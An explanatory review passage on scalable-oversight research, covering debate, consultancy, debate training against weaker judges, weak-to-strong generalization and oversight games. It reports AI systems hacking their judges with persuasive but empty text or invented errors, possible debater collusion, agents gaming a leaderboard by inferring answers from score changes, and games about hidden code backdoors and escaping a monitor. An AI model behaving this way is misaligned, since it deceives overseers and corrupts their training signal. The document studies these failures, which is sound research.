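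Comparing debate with a forced consultant tests whether an opponent protects the judge from a liar, while comparing it with a free consultant tests whether debate improves on something close to ordinary RLHF. A developer choosing a training method needs the second comparison.

### Code and logic puzzles, 2026

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, uses the free consultant and withholds no information from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem. A copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees with the solution and why. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to argue for an answer it does not accept.

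The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems, with solutions checked by hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a rule from example grids and apply it exactly to a new one. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything.

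| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler judge instructions) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
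| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

The experiment could easily have missed gains of less than about three to five points in the last two pairs, so those results rule out a large benefit but not a small one.

In the three successful pairs, the rate at which the judge approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, while the rate at which it rejected correct ones stayed about the same. Reducing false approvals is more useful to a developer who trains on the verdicts. On the programming problems, the researchers also tried adding a second consultant instead of a critic. The judge did no better with the stronger pair of models and worse with the weaker pair, so the gain did not come simply from having more to read.

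The programming results do not support explaining the split by how much stronger the debaters were than the judge. The debater solved 8.5 points more problems than the judge in the pair that benefited, and 8.7 and 13.2 points more in the two that did not.

### A condition that researchers can measure first

The researchers' explanation is that the critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

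In the three successful pairs, the critic clearly outperformed a judge who saw only the problem and the solution. With the critic's help, the judge scored within three points of the critic. In the gpt-oss pair the critic was slightly worse than the unaided judge, and in the weaker Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better, so these two judges had almost nothing to gain from their critics.

Some judges also checked solutions less often when they had a critic. The researchers reviewed the reasoning behind correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the solution itself. In the successful pairs, it had done so 78% to 100% of the time, with or without a critic. With a critic, the gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31%, and the small Qwen judge's fell from 61–67% to 25–53%.

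Researchers can check this condition in advance, unlike the general complaint that the debaters were too weak. They can have the judge and the critic each mark the same solutions to problems with known answers, then compare their scores. A short trial in which the judge sees the critic's comments will show whether the judge still does its own checking. If it doesn't, or if the critic scores no higher than the judge, a null result means little because nobody should expect debate to help. But if the critic scores clearly higher, the judge does its own checking, and debate still doesn't help, a proponent can no longer blame weak debaters.

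The researchers call the condition a hypothesis and warn that five pairs are too few to establish a law. A measure with no connection to debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successes above the two failures. The researchers report that two other measures, including the judge's own problem-solving ability, did not predict the split. If all three measures were irrelevant and independent, there would be about a 27% chance that at least one fit perfectly. The transcripts make a coincidence less likely, because they show judges using the critic's signal in some pairs and ignoring it in others.

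The experiment can't separate the two parts of the condition either, because both failed in the same pairs. It also can't fully separate the condition from the models' general ability, since the logic puzzles were much harder than the programming problems.

One follow-up supports the part about the critic's lead. The researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the stronger Qwen3.5-122B and left every argument unchanged. The judge's score rose from 69.2 to 80.5 with consultancy but only from 83.3 to 83.7 with debate, so debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Since the arguments were the same, the size of the advantage depended on how far the critic was ahead of the judge, not just on how well it argued.

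It is also unclear how much of the gain came from debating, because the critic's opening comment was enough to produce all of it. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only that comment gave the same verdict as judges who saw the whole exchange 94% to 99% of the time. This looks more like the benefit of a good second opinion than of a contest in which each side exposes the other's lies. The critics were also not trying to mislead anyone, so the experiment does not show whether a judge's checking would work against a critic that was trying to.

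The condition cannot explain the older null results without new experiments. The researchers say it does not apply cleanly to debates in which each side is assigned an answer, as in the main tests by Kenton and colleagues. As with PGR, researchers can measure the critic's lead only on questions that someone can already answer.

### Experts who are free to agree

Most weak judges in another experiment did better when the stronger models tried to reach agreement instead of debating. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, took two strong models that had given different answers to a difficult exam question, where one answer was correct. In the debate version, each model defended its answer for five rounds. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and each could keep its answer or switch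 to the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five rounds. In both versions, a much weaker model then gave the final answer.

The table gives the judges' average accuracy on 620 questions. In the row for separate arguments, the judge read both experts' cases, but neither expert saw the other's.

| What the judge received | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
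| No help | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Two separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Cooperative discussion | 56.5% | 67.6% |

On every question, exactly one of the two experts was right, so a judge who picked between their answers at random would score 50%. Judges averaged 49.2% with debate over all conditions. Debate more than doubled their unaided accuracy here, but they seem to have learned which two answers to consider and little about which was right. They averaged 57.0% overall when they read the two arguments separately.

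Weak debaters are not a convincing explanation for this result. The experts were far more capable than the GPT-4 debaters the NYU team used, and each defended an answer it had reached itself. A proponent of debate could still object that nobody had trained them to debate. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were more obviously weak. When Jiang and colleagues varied the judge for the first pair of experts, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate beat cooperation by about three points with stronger ones. This fits the idea that a judge must be able to check an argument to benefit from it.

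Jiang and colleagues also prove that cooperation does at least as well as debate when the judge is weak enough, provided the experts' confidence matches how often they are right. The proof assumes that a judge with no ability of its own can only guess between two experts who disagree. Such a judge is less able than Irving and colleagues' argument requires, so the result does not conflict with their theorem.

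The result does not make cooperation a safer replacement for debate. When the experts agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it was hardly supervising them. A judge who always trusted the better expert of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more than the 62.1% that cooperation achieved. Jiang and colleagues assume the experts reason honestly, and warn of "agreement traps" in which both settle on the same wrong answer. Debate is meant for systems that may be dishonest, and this experiment had no dishonest expert for an opponent to expose.

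### How the prediction fared

The best evidence that the debaters were too weak comes from debates about texts the judges couldn't read. The NYU team predicted in 2023 that better debaters would make judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues then showed this across 20 debaters, with human judges reaching 88% accuracy on the strongest. It therefore seems fair to blame GPT-4's poor debating for its failure to benefit from debate in 2023. But these were also the tests in which debaters could help judges largely by finding the right quotation.

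When no information is hidden from the judge, stronger debaters are not enough to make debate work. Debate helped three of five pairs on code and logic, against a harder baseline than the one used in 2023 and 2024, but it barely helped weak judges on expert exam questions despite strong debaters. These results support the narrower claim that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checks the criticism.

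A direct test would keep the small Qwen judge and give it a series of stronger critics. If debate begins to help once the critic has a clear lead, the earlier failure was due to a weak critic. If the judge still summarises the criticism without checking it, stronger debaters will not solve the problem for that judge.

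## What happens when models are trained to win over the judge?

Proponents also reply that today's models are not trying to deceive anyone. Experimenters can partly make up for this by training models to win over the judge, because a model can learn to fool a judge without intending to.

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times and a judge approves five attempts. Three of those five are right, and the other two are wrong but written in a confident manner that this judge tends to accept. Training pushes the model towards all five, and so towards the manner as well as the mathematics. The confident manner may win approval on every problem, while the mathematics helps only on similar ones. After enough training, the model can become very good at winning approval without getting better at the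 task. Researchers call this reward hacking, or judge hacking when the model exploits a judge's mistakes.

Training a model against a weaker judge therefore reproduces the strong optimisation that earlier tests lacked, though not deliberate deception.

### Training experiments before 2026

Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human feedback can teach a model to give convincing but factually flawed answers. They did not use debate, so their finding shows the problem debate is meant to solve.

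The first attempts to train debaters used the science-fiction stories the judge could not read. Ansh Radhakrishnan described one in a 2023 progress update from Anthropic. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael reported another in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a judge whose stated confidence matched how often it was right, then had a model debate itself and trained it towards the arguments this judge preferred. Judges became more accurate, which the team presented as the first evidence that training models to win debates has this effect. The gain was modest, about 4% according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper.

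In both experiments, each debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Training could therefore make the model argue better, but the experiments could not show whether a model free to choose its answer would choose the right one more often.

### Training against a weaker judge, 2026

Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026. Zachary Kenton, who also led the 2024 nine-task study, and his colleagues describe the experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human evaluators in RLHF.

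The team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the team never updated. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems held back for testing. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The team used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run.

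They compared three ways of training:

- **Single-player training.** The model wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether it was correct. The model's reward was the share of votes in its favour.
- **Debate.** A second copy of the model, the critic, saw the solution and criticised it before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both roles trained the same model.
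- **Training on true answers.** An automatic check against the correct answer replaced the judge. This run served as an approximate ceiling.

In single-player training, the solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy rose at first and then fell. The solver learned to include text that persuaded the judge but added nothing to the mathematics. The judge's written reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and its verdicts grew less and less accurate. In debate, the verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off without falling.

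| Condition | Accuracy on held-back problems |
|---|---|
| The judge solving problems itself | 66.7% |
| Single-player training, at its peak | 72.6% |
| Debate, at its peak | 74.7% |
| Training on true answers, at its peak | 77.3% |

The team summarises the result as 45% of the performance gap recovered:

$$\frac{0.7474-0.7263}{0.7730-0.7263}=\frac{0.0211}{0.0467}\approx 0.45.$$

This number can't be compared with the PGR that Burns and colleagues reported for weak-to-strong training. They measured the gap from the weak supervisor's accuracy, whereas the DeepMind team measured it from the peak of single-player training. Measured from the judge's 66.7%, debate recovered about 76% of the gap and single-player training about 56%.

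The 45% is also less certain than it looks, because it is one small difference divided by another. The lower end of the team's 95% interval for debate is 73.7%. If that were the true figure and the other two stayed the same, debate would have recovered only 23%. The team ran the ceiling condition once. It also acknowledges that it treated repeated attempts at the same question as independent in its statistics, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

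Debate's steady accuracy matters more than its two-point lead at the peak. To stop single-player training at its best point, a developer needs the correct answers to tell when accuracy starts to fall. A developer without them would see only a rising reward and keep training.

Debate may only have delayed the hacking. To keep training stable, the team cut the learning rate in debate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so each step put less pressure on the solver to please the judge. The main comparison does not include a single-player run slowed down in the same way, which would have tested this directly. However, the team played solvers and critics from different stages of training against one another and found that both had roughly stopped improving by about 40% of the way through. This makes a plateau more likely than a slow decline, at least within these runs.

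The team tried other remedies for hacking. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to choose the better one led to faster hacking than in single-player training. Requiring short numbered steps lowered the peak and led to a worse collapse. In preliminary runs, debate against a critic that was not itself trained did no better than single-player training. None of these alternatives worked as well as debate against a trained critic.

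### A weaker judge and models told to be wrong

The team then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. In single-player training, the solver hacked this judge faster. Debate with one critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and adding a round in which the solver answered the critic slowed it more. With that extra round, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. The extra round had not helped with the normal judge, whose verdicts had remained reliable without it.

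In the transcripts with the weakened judge, critics mostly won by making unfounded accusations, and solvers responded with more forceful persuasion. The DeepMind team writes that these behaviours "are not what we would have hoped for", although it regards the better verdicts as tentative support for extra rounds.

In another experiment, the team instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower but rose during training to about the same peak as before. The team thinks the model found it easier to win by ignoring the instruction and solving the problem. Debate again kept the judge more reliable than single-player training. But the solver also learned to ignore the instruction when it trained without a critic, so its recovery is evidence about the strength of training more than about debate.

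Instructing the critic to be honest worked no better. The standard prompt told it to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, when it behaved like a critic told to attack every solution, because its reward rose only when the judge rejected the solver's answer. When the team told both players to mislead the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept believing it, yet the solver became about as accurate as before.

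These runs support the claim that training can create deceptive behaviour without any intent to deceive. They also limit how far proponents can rely on the honesty of current models, since prompting the models to be honest did not keep them honest once they were rewarded for winning.

Debate can succeed even if the critic is dishonest. Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their colleagues explain in their account of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. On this view, the critic may lie as long as its attacks make the solver more accurate.

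### Is the word limit tuning or a rescue?

Debate worked in this experiment only with a limit on the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The judge was biased towards long answers, and the critic had learned to exploit this. The team then penalised critiques above a set length, trying limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. The limits did not apply to the critic's private reasoning.

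A proponent has some grounds for calling this ordinary tuning. The 2018 proposal already had agents make short statements. The team reported the failure openly, and all three limits gave similar results, so success did not depend on finding one exact limit. The team also tried to repair the single-player method, including by limiting the length of each step, but none of the repairs helped.

But the word limit doesn't remove the judge's bias towards length, and at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game. The limit may also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle flaw. That would matter most for a superhuman critic, since the flaws it finds may be hard to explain briefly to a weaker judge. The researchers accept this drawback and say that with current models and protocols, hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless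 developers restrict the players.

This concession makes debate harder to refute by experiment, because a proponent can blame any later failure on unsuitable restrictions. The word limit could become an excuse of this kind, depending on how researchers use it. If they choose a limit using mathematics problems and it still works, unchanged, on another subject or a stronger model, it is a modest design choice. If they have to find a new restriction each time by checking results against correct answers, the method will not help on the tasks it is meant for, where nobody has the answers.

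Researchers could still detect some hacking without knowing the correct answers. If a solver is right about 70% of the time and the critic still wins almost every debate, the judge must be wrong in most of them. A developer who roughly knew the solver's accuracy could notice this from the win rate alone. A critic that won only slightly too often would be much harder to catch.

### Critics that exploited the judge

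Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result with a similar design in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained the open model Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics, with either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B itself as judge.

The solver's accuracy rose in every run. With the weaker judge, debate ranked between single-player training and training on true answers, as the team had predicted. But in the longer version of the debate, the smaller judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps because it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language, and this swayed the judge. The Qwen judge also got worse, but more slowly and to a lesser degree.

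The solver can keep improving while the judge gets worse, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 70% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 65% of the wrong ones. The judge is then right 66.5% of the time. Now suppose the critic's attacks make the judge accept only 20% of the correct solutions and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge is now right only 42.5% of the time. But in both cases a correct solution is 15 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so the solver gains equally from being correct.

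Most earlier tests of debate measured only how often the judge was right. Judge accuracy doesn't always track the quality of the training signal, so a change in accuracy doesn't show what training would produce. For a developer who wants an accurate solver, the difference between how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones matters more.

Comparing the two studies, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* stresses that Wells and colleagues' problems were too easy. At the start, the Qwen model could already solve most of them and recognise most wrong answers, which is probably why Wells and colleagues had to limit how long it could reason. DeepMind used harder problems and a more capable model that had room to improve.

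This may explain some of the difference. If most solutions are correct, a critic can seldom win by finding a real error, so it has more to gain from inventing one. But this does not explain why DeepMind's critics also took over when they had no word limit. Wells and colleagues allowed each turn up to 768 tokens (several hundred words), much more than DeepMind's longest limit. Although their headlines differ, both studies found that a critic with enough space learned to exploit the judge. DeepMind then restricted the space.

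Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, under which the critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution and also speaks last. They expect similar behaviour from other models. DeepMind's weakened-judge experiment gives some support to the concern about speaking order, since the judge held up better when the solver had the final word. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising critics for attacks that the solver can expose as baseless, or having both sides make their closing statements at once. They do not know whether such changes would produce a robust protocol or leave researchers "playing 'whack-a-mole'" with subtler failures.

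They ask readers not to rely heavily on their positive result either, because they showed results from one random seed and, before training, had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the single-player version. One of the four researchers, Jacob Pfau, co-wrote the debate safety case with Hilton and Irving, so someone who helped develop the case for debate also reported one of its failures.

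### Simulating the pressure without training

Training runs are expensive and hard to repeat, so Pfau and another group looked for a cheaper way to apply pressure. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored the combinations. To imitate a solver trained to win, the team drew several solutions at random and kept the one the judge scored highest, drawing more solutions to apply more pressure. They could strengthen the critic the same way without changing the solver, which a normal training run does not allow.

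This can expose hacking. Suppose one of the 50 solutions is wrong but gets the highest score from the judge. A single random draw picks it 2% of the time. If the team draws ten times and keeps the highest-scoring solution, it ends up with that solution about 18% of the time.

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to argue and covered 28 questions on programming, formal mathematical proofs and visual puzzles. When the solver faced only the judge, stronger selection lowered its accuracy on programming and proofs even as its win rate rose. On the puzzles, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced the loss of accuracy on programming and proofs. Letting the solver reply in a further round helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs, where the solver gained more from extra space to think.

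Strengthening the critic made almost no measurable difference, and an ordinary prompted critic provided nearly all the benefit. This conflicts with DeepMind's preliminary runs, in which an untrained critic did not help and the team concluded that the critic had to learn alongside the solver. Debate relies on opponents forcing each other to improve. If a fixed critic does as well, the method looks more like asking for a good second opinion, as it did in the code and logic experiments without training.

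Gould and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question. Their estimates became noisier as they strengthened the critic, and some solvers were already close to the best score available, so they could have missed a small benefit. Their method also treats each question separately, whereas real training can teach a solver a trick that works on every question, and the solver can learn a fixed critic's weaknesses over thousands of debates. The DeepMind team found signs of such tricks when it trained on only a fifth of its data, as skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics.

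Gould and colleagues therefore treat a good result in their simulation as necessary but not sufficient for debate training to work. They also say that if debate training does not help on tasks with checkable answers, it almost certainly will not help on tasks without them. A proponent who accepts this also accepts that failure on checkable tasks would count against the scheme.

### Errors that every judge makes

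Training a critic to win over the judge is dangerous because the judge's mistakes follow a pattern. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk about his research at AISI, Voudouris argues that debate can be exploited whenever the judge makes systematic errors, since debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots.

Suppose a dispute can end at any of 100 simple questions, and the judge always gets the same two wrong. The judge would be 98% accurate on average over questions picked at random. But a dishonest debater who can choose where the dispute ends, and can place its error there, may win every time. Neither a test of average accuracy nor a debate between models that had never had a reason to look for those two questions would reveal this.

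Proponents cannot dismiss this demand as unfair, because *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) had already required a scheme to stay safe both when people's answers contain random noise and when people are consistently wrong. Repeating a question averages out the noise but does not correct a consistent error.

Voudouris proposes juries of human judges as a partial remedy. If three jurors each make independent mistakes 10% of the time, a majority of them is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they share a blind spot, voting does not help and can make errors more frequent. On a question that each juror gets wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time, even if their errors are otherwise independent.

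People have weaknesses that a debater could use. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed a crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to appeal to a known bias in human judgement. Judges moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). This happened whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

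The experiment shows that presentation can shift human verdicts, but it does not show that liars benefit more than honest debaters, since either side could use the same methods. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had shifted at least one AI judge's verdict, so the effect would probably be smaller in ordinary debates. The researchers did not train the debaters. Training could produce stronger methods than the ones the researchers wrote, or teach the honest side to counter them.

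Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested juries. About half their judges began with a false belief about the topic, so the experiment tested the belief bias that Irving and colleagues worried about in 2018. After reading a debate, single human judges rose from 41% to 58% accuracy, and groups of people who voted rose from 43% to 63%. Panels of AI judges did not improve significantly, and increasing them from three to seven members made no significant difference. When the panel consisted of copies of one model, members with a correct minority view gave it up more often than members with a mistaken one.

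These results fit the warning about shared errors, which matters most to a developer who uses copies of one AI model as judges. But the debaters argued for fixed statements and were not trained against the judges, so Carro and colleagues describe their results as evidence about average cases. They credit Voudouris, Witte and Akata with the point that worst-case robustness is crucial. No one appears to have tested a jury, human or AI, against debaters trained to beat it.

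### A model that deceives on purpose

All the 2026 training experiments started from models that tried to win when researchers rewarded them for winning. A capable model with its own aims might lose on purpose, or both copies could cooperate to mislead the judge.

In the DeepMind design, the two players' rewards from the judge always add up to one. If the critic ignores a false claim, the solver gains what the critic loses, so a model rewarded only for the total would earn the same whether or not the debate was honest. Training discourages the critic from cooperating with the solver in this way because it rewards each role separately. A critic that exposes the claim earns more than one that stays silent, so exposing it becomes more common. But this works only if the model sometimes tries to expose the claim, which is the exploration condition in the debate safety case.

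The DeepMind researchers accept the limitation. They say debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win, and that models which are already somewhat misaligned "could easily collude". They plan to start with models that are not misaligned enough to collude and use debate to keep them that way.

Telling a solver to give wrong answers does not test that plan against a model determined to deceive. The instruction gave the solver no lasting aim to protect, and in some transcripts the answer itself revealed that it was meant to be wrong. The team calls the experiment a "relatively mild stress test" and leaves testing models that have learned to misbehave for future work.

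## Do results at small capability gaps carry over to large ones?

The proponents' third reply is that small capability gaps explain the disappointing results. If so, the share of the gap that a scheme closes should stay the same or grow as the gap widens. Weak-to-strong training is the easiest scheme to test this on, because a researcher can pair almost any two models. The share grows with the gap on some tasks and shrinks on others.

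### Weak-to-strong training at many sizes of gap

In 2023, Burns and colleagues paired teachers and students of many sizes from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task: 22 language benchmarks converted to yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles in which the model has to find the best move, and predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The table gives the performance gap recovered (PGR) when the student simply trains on the teacher's labels.

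| Task | PGR | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | More than 20% even at very large gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Above 40% at small gaps, close to zero with the smallest teachers | Falls |
| Preferred chatbot replies | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Stays low |

The language results fit the proponents' prediction, but the chess results contradict it. A researcher who had tested chess only at small gaps would have seen a PGR above 40% and greatly overestimated it at large ones. Of the three tasks, the chatbot task is closest to how developers train models, and the method did poorly on it even at small gaps.

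Burns and colleagues found two remedies for large gaps, but neither worked in every setting. On the language benchmarks, adding a training term that encourages confident predictions raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. With smaller students, adding the term gave slightly worse results than plain training.

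Bootstrapping crosses the capability gap in stages. On chess, a small model taught a slightly larger one, and so on through two intermediate models to the final student. Accuracy then kept rising with the size of the student instead of levelling off. In preliminary trials, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language benchmarks and not at all on the chatbot task.

Experiments at small gaps can also miss problems that appear at large ones. On the chatbot task, a student only slightly larger than its teacher usually improved throughout training, but a much larger student often began to get worse during its first pass through the training data, because it had started to fit the teacher's mistakes. Stopping training when the student performed best would have raised the PGR on this task by about 5 percentage points, but identifying that point requires the correct answers.

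More encouragingly, larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although training pushed all of them to copy the teacher. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for other models to fit. They also warn that human errors may be much easier for a superhuman model to predict, so this trend might not continue when people are the teachers.

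The PGR can also stay constant while avoidable errors increase. Suppose a teacher scores 60%, and its student could reach 70% with correct labels. If the student recovers half the gap, it scores 65%, which is 5 points below what it could reach. A stronger student that could reach 96% and also recovers half the gap scores 78%, which is 18 points short. The PGR is 50% in both cases, but for a safety classifier, the avoidable errors matter more than the PGR.

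### Unfamiliar data and corrected labels

In these experiments, the teacher learned its task on the same kind of data that it later labelled. People supervising a superhuman system would have to judge work unlike anything they had learned from. To imitate this, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a weak classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label 19 types of corrupted photograph. The student trained on those labels did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 types, whereas on ordinary photographs the student did better.

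Changing the data turned a gain into a loss, even though neither model changed in size. Measuring the gap by model size therefore leaves out the supervisor's familiarity with the work, which also affects the result.

Jeon and colleagues proposed a fix that uses several weak teachers. Teachers vary more in quality on unfamiliar data, so it helps to find out which of them to trust. The student trains first on examples where all the teachers agree. It then trains on all the examples while the training procedure adjusts the weight given to each teacher's labels. The best teacher usually ended up with the most weight, although the student wasn't told which was best. On unfamiliar data, the method beat the best alternative by more than 30% on image classification, text classification and preference tasks. It depends on at least one teacher performing reasonably well, and it can't help much if every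 teacher makes the same mistake.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also attributes much of the limit to the teacher. Its theoretical bounds depend on how accurate the weak model is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. They also imply that a strong model should not train too long on weak labels, which agrees with the decline that Burns and colleagues saw on the chatbot task. A more hopeful result, for tasks with numerical answers, is that under certain assumptions the student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree.

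In label refinement, the strong model first reads some weakly labelled examples, infers which way of answering they illustrate, and rewrites the labels in that way. The error that Somerstep and colleagues found in this approach also starts with the teacher, because mistakes in the weak labels can lead the strong model to infer the wrong way of answering. Suppose the examples all illustrate method A, but their errors lead the model to conclude 10% of the time that they illustrate method B. Then 10% of the new labels come from the wrong method, and producing more labels in the same way doesn't reduce that share.

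### A near-perfect score on a small pair of models

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported by far the best weak-to-strong result on small models and an attempt to repeat it on a large one. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. The task was again to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

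Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The Claude agents worked separately, shared their findings on a forum and received a score for every method they submitted. They worked a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and their best method reached 0.97. On this pair of models, that method did almost as well as training on correct answers.

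Anthropic's researchers then tested in two steps how far the agents' methods carried over. They first applied two of the methods to new subjects with the same models, and could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics. On checking code it scored 0.47, about double the human result. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

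In the second step, researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and the company's own data on which replies people find helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise.

Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method this was. The summary calls it the agents' "most effective method", but the full account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the small pair. If the full account is right, nobody has reported trying the 0.97 method on a large model.

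The method that Wen and colleagues name is a form of label refinement:

1. The researchers ask the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders.
2. They estimate how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example.
3. They combine the teacher's label with the strong model's own leaning to get a corrected label.
4. They train the strong model on the corrected labels, use the improved model to correct the labels again, and repeat.

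This works only if the strong model's own leanings are informative. On the production data, those leanings were too weak to correct many labels, which Wen and colleagues identify as the cause of the failure. They suspect they drew out the leanings badly, because they had the model answer only "A" or "B" without reasoning first.

This explanation came after the result, as did several replies from proponents of debate. But anyone with access to the model can test it by letting the model reason before it chooses. If the corrected labels improve, seeing the gain would show that the explanation was right, and not seeing it would show that the fault lies in the method.

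The method clearly failed to carry over to a larger scale in this trial. The trial is much weaker evidence about weak-to-strong training as a whole, because the researchers tried only one idea. They also changed the models, the data and the training system together, so the failure can't be attributed to the size of the gap. Most directly, the trial shows that the score of 0.97 is poor evidence that a method will work on a different pair of models.

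The score of 0.97 also calls for caution because the agents could submit as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test questions. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the model that happened to score best. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct answer from the change in their score. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents had not developed the method on those subjects.

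A later experiment had more success with a larger model. Anthropic (August 2026) describes agents that looked for ways to make a model less deceptive. The best method they found on Gemma-2-2B remained effective on Gemma-2-9B, which is 4.5 times larger. But the problem was different from the one in the earlier experiment, and both models came from the same family.

### Four oversight games and a 400-point gap

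The experiments so far measure the gap by the size of the models. Engels and colleagues tried to measure ability itself and to predict how oversight would do at gaps that no one had tested. They had 14 language models play four games. In each game, an overseer tries to stop an opponent who wants to get past it:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy among the players by talking and voting.
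- **Debate.** Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks one.
- **Backdoor Code.** One model hides a flaw in a working program, and another checks the program.
- **Wargames.** A monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping its company, and a third model narrates the events and decides whether the AI got out.

They gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer's expected chance of winning is

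$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

When the overseer is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1, and $p$ is 1/11, or about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at a particular game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers. They plotted skill in each game against general ability and fitted a line. A 400-point gap in general ability corresponds to a 400-point gap in a game only if the fitted lines happen to give that result.

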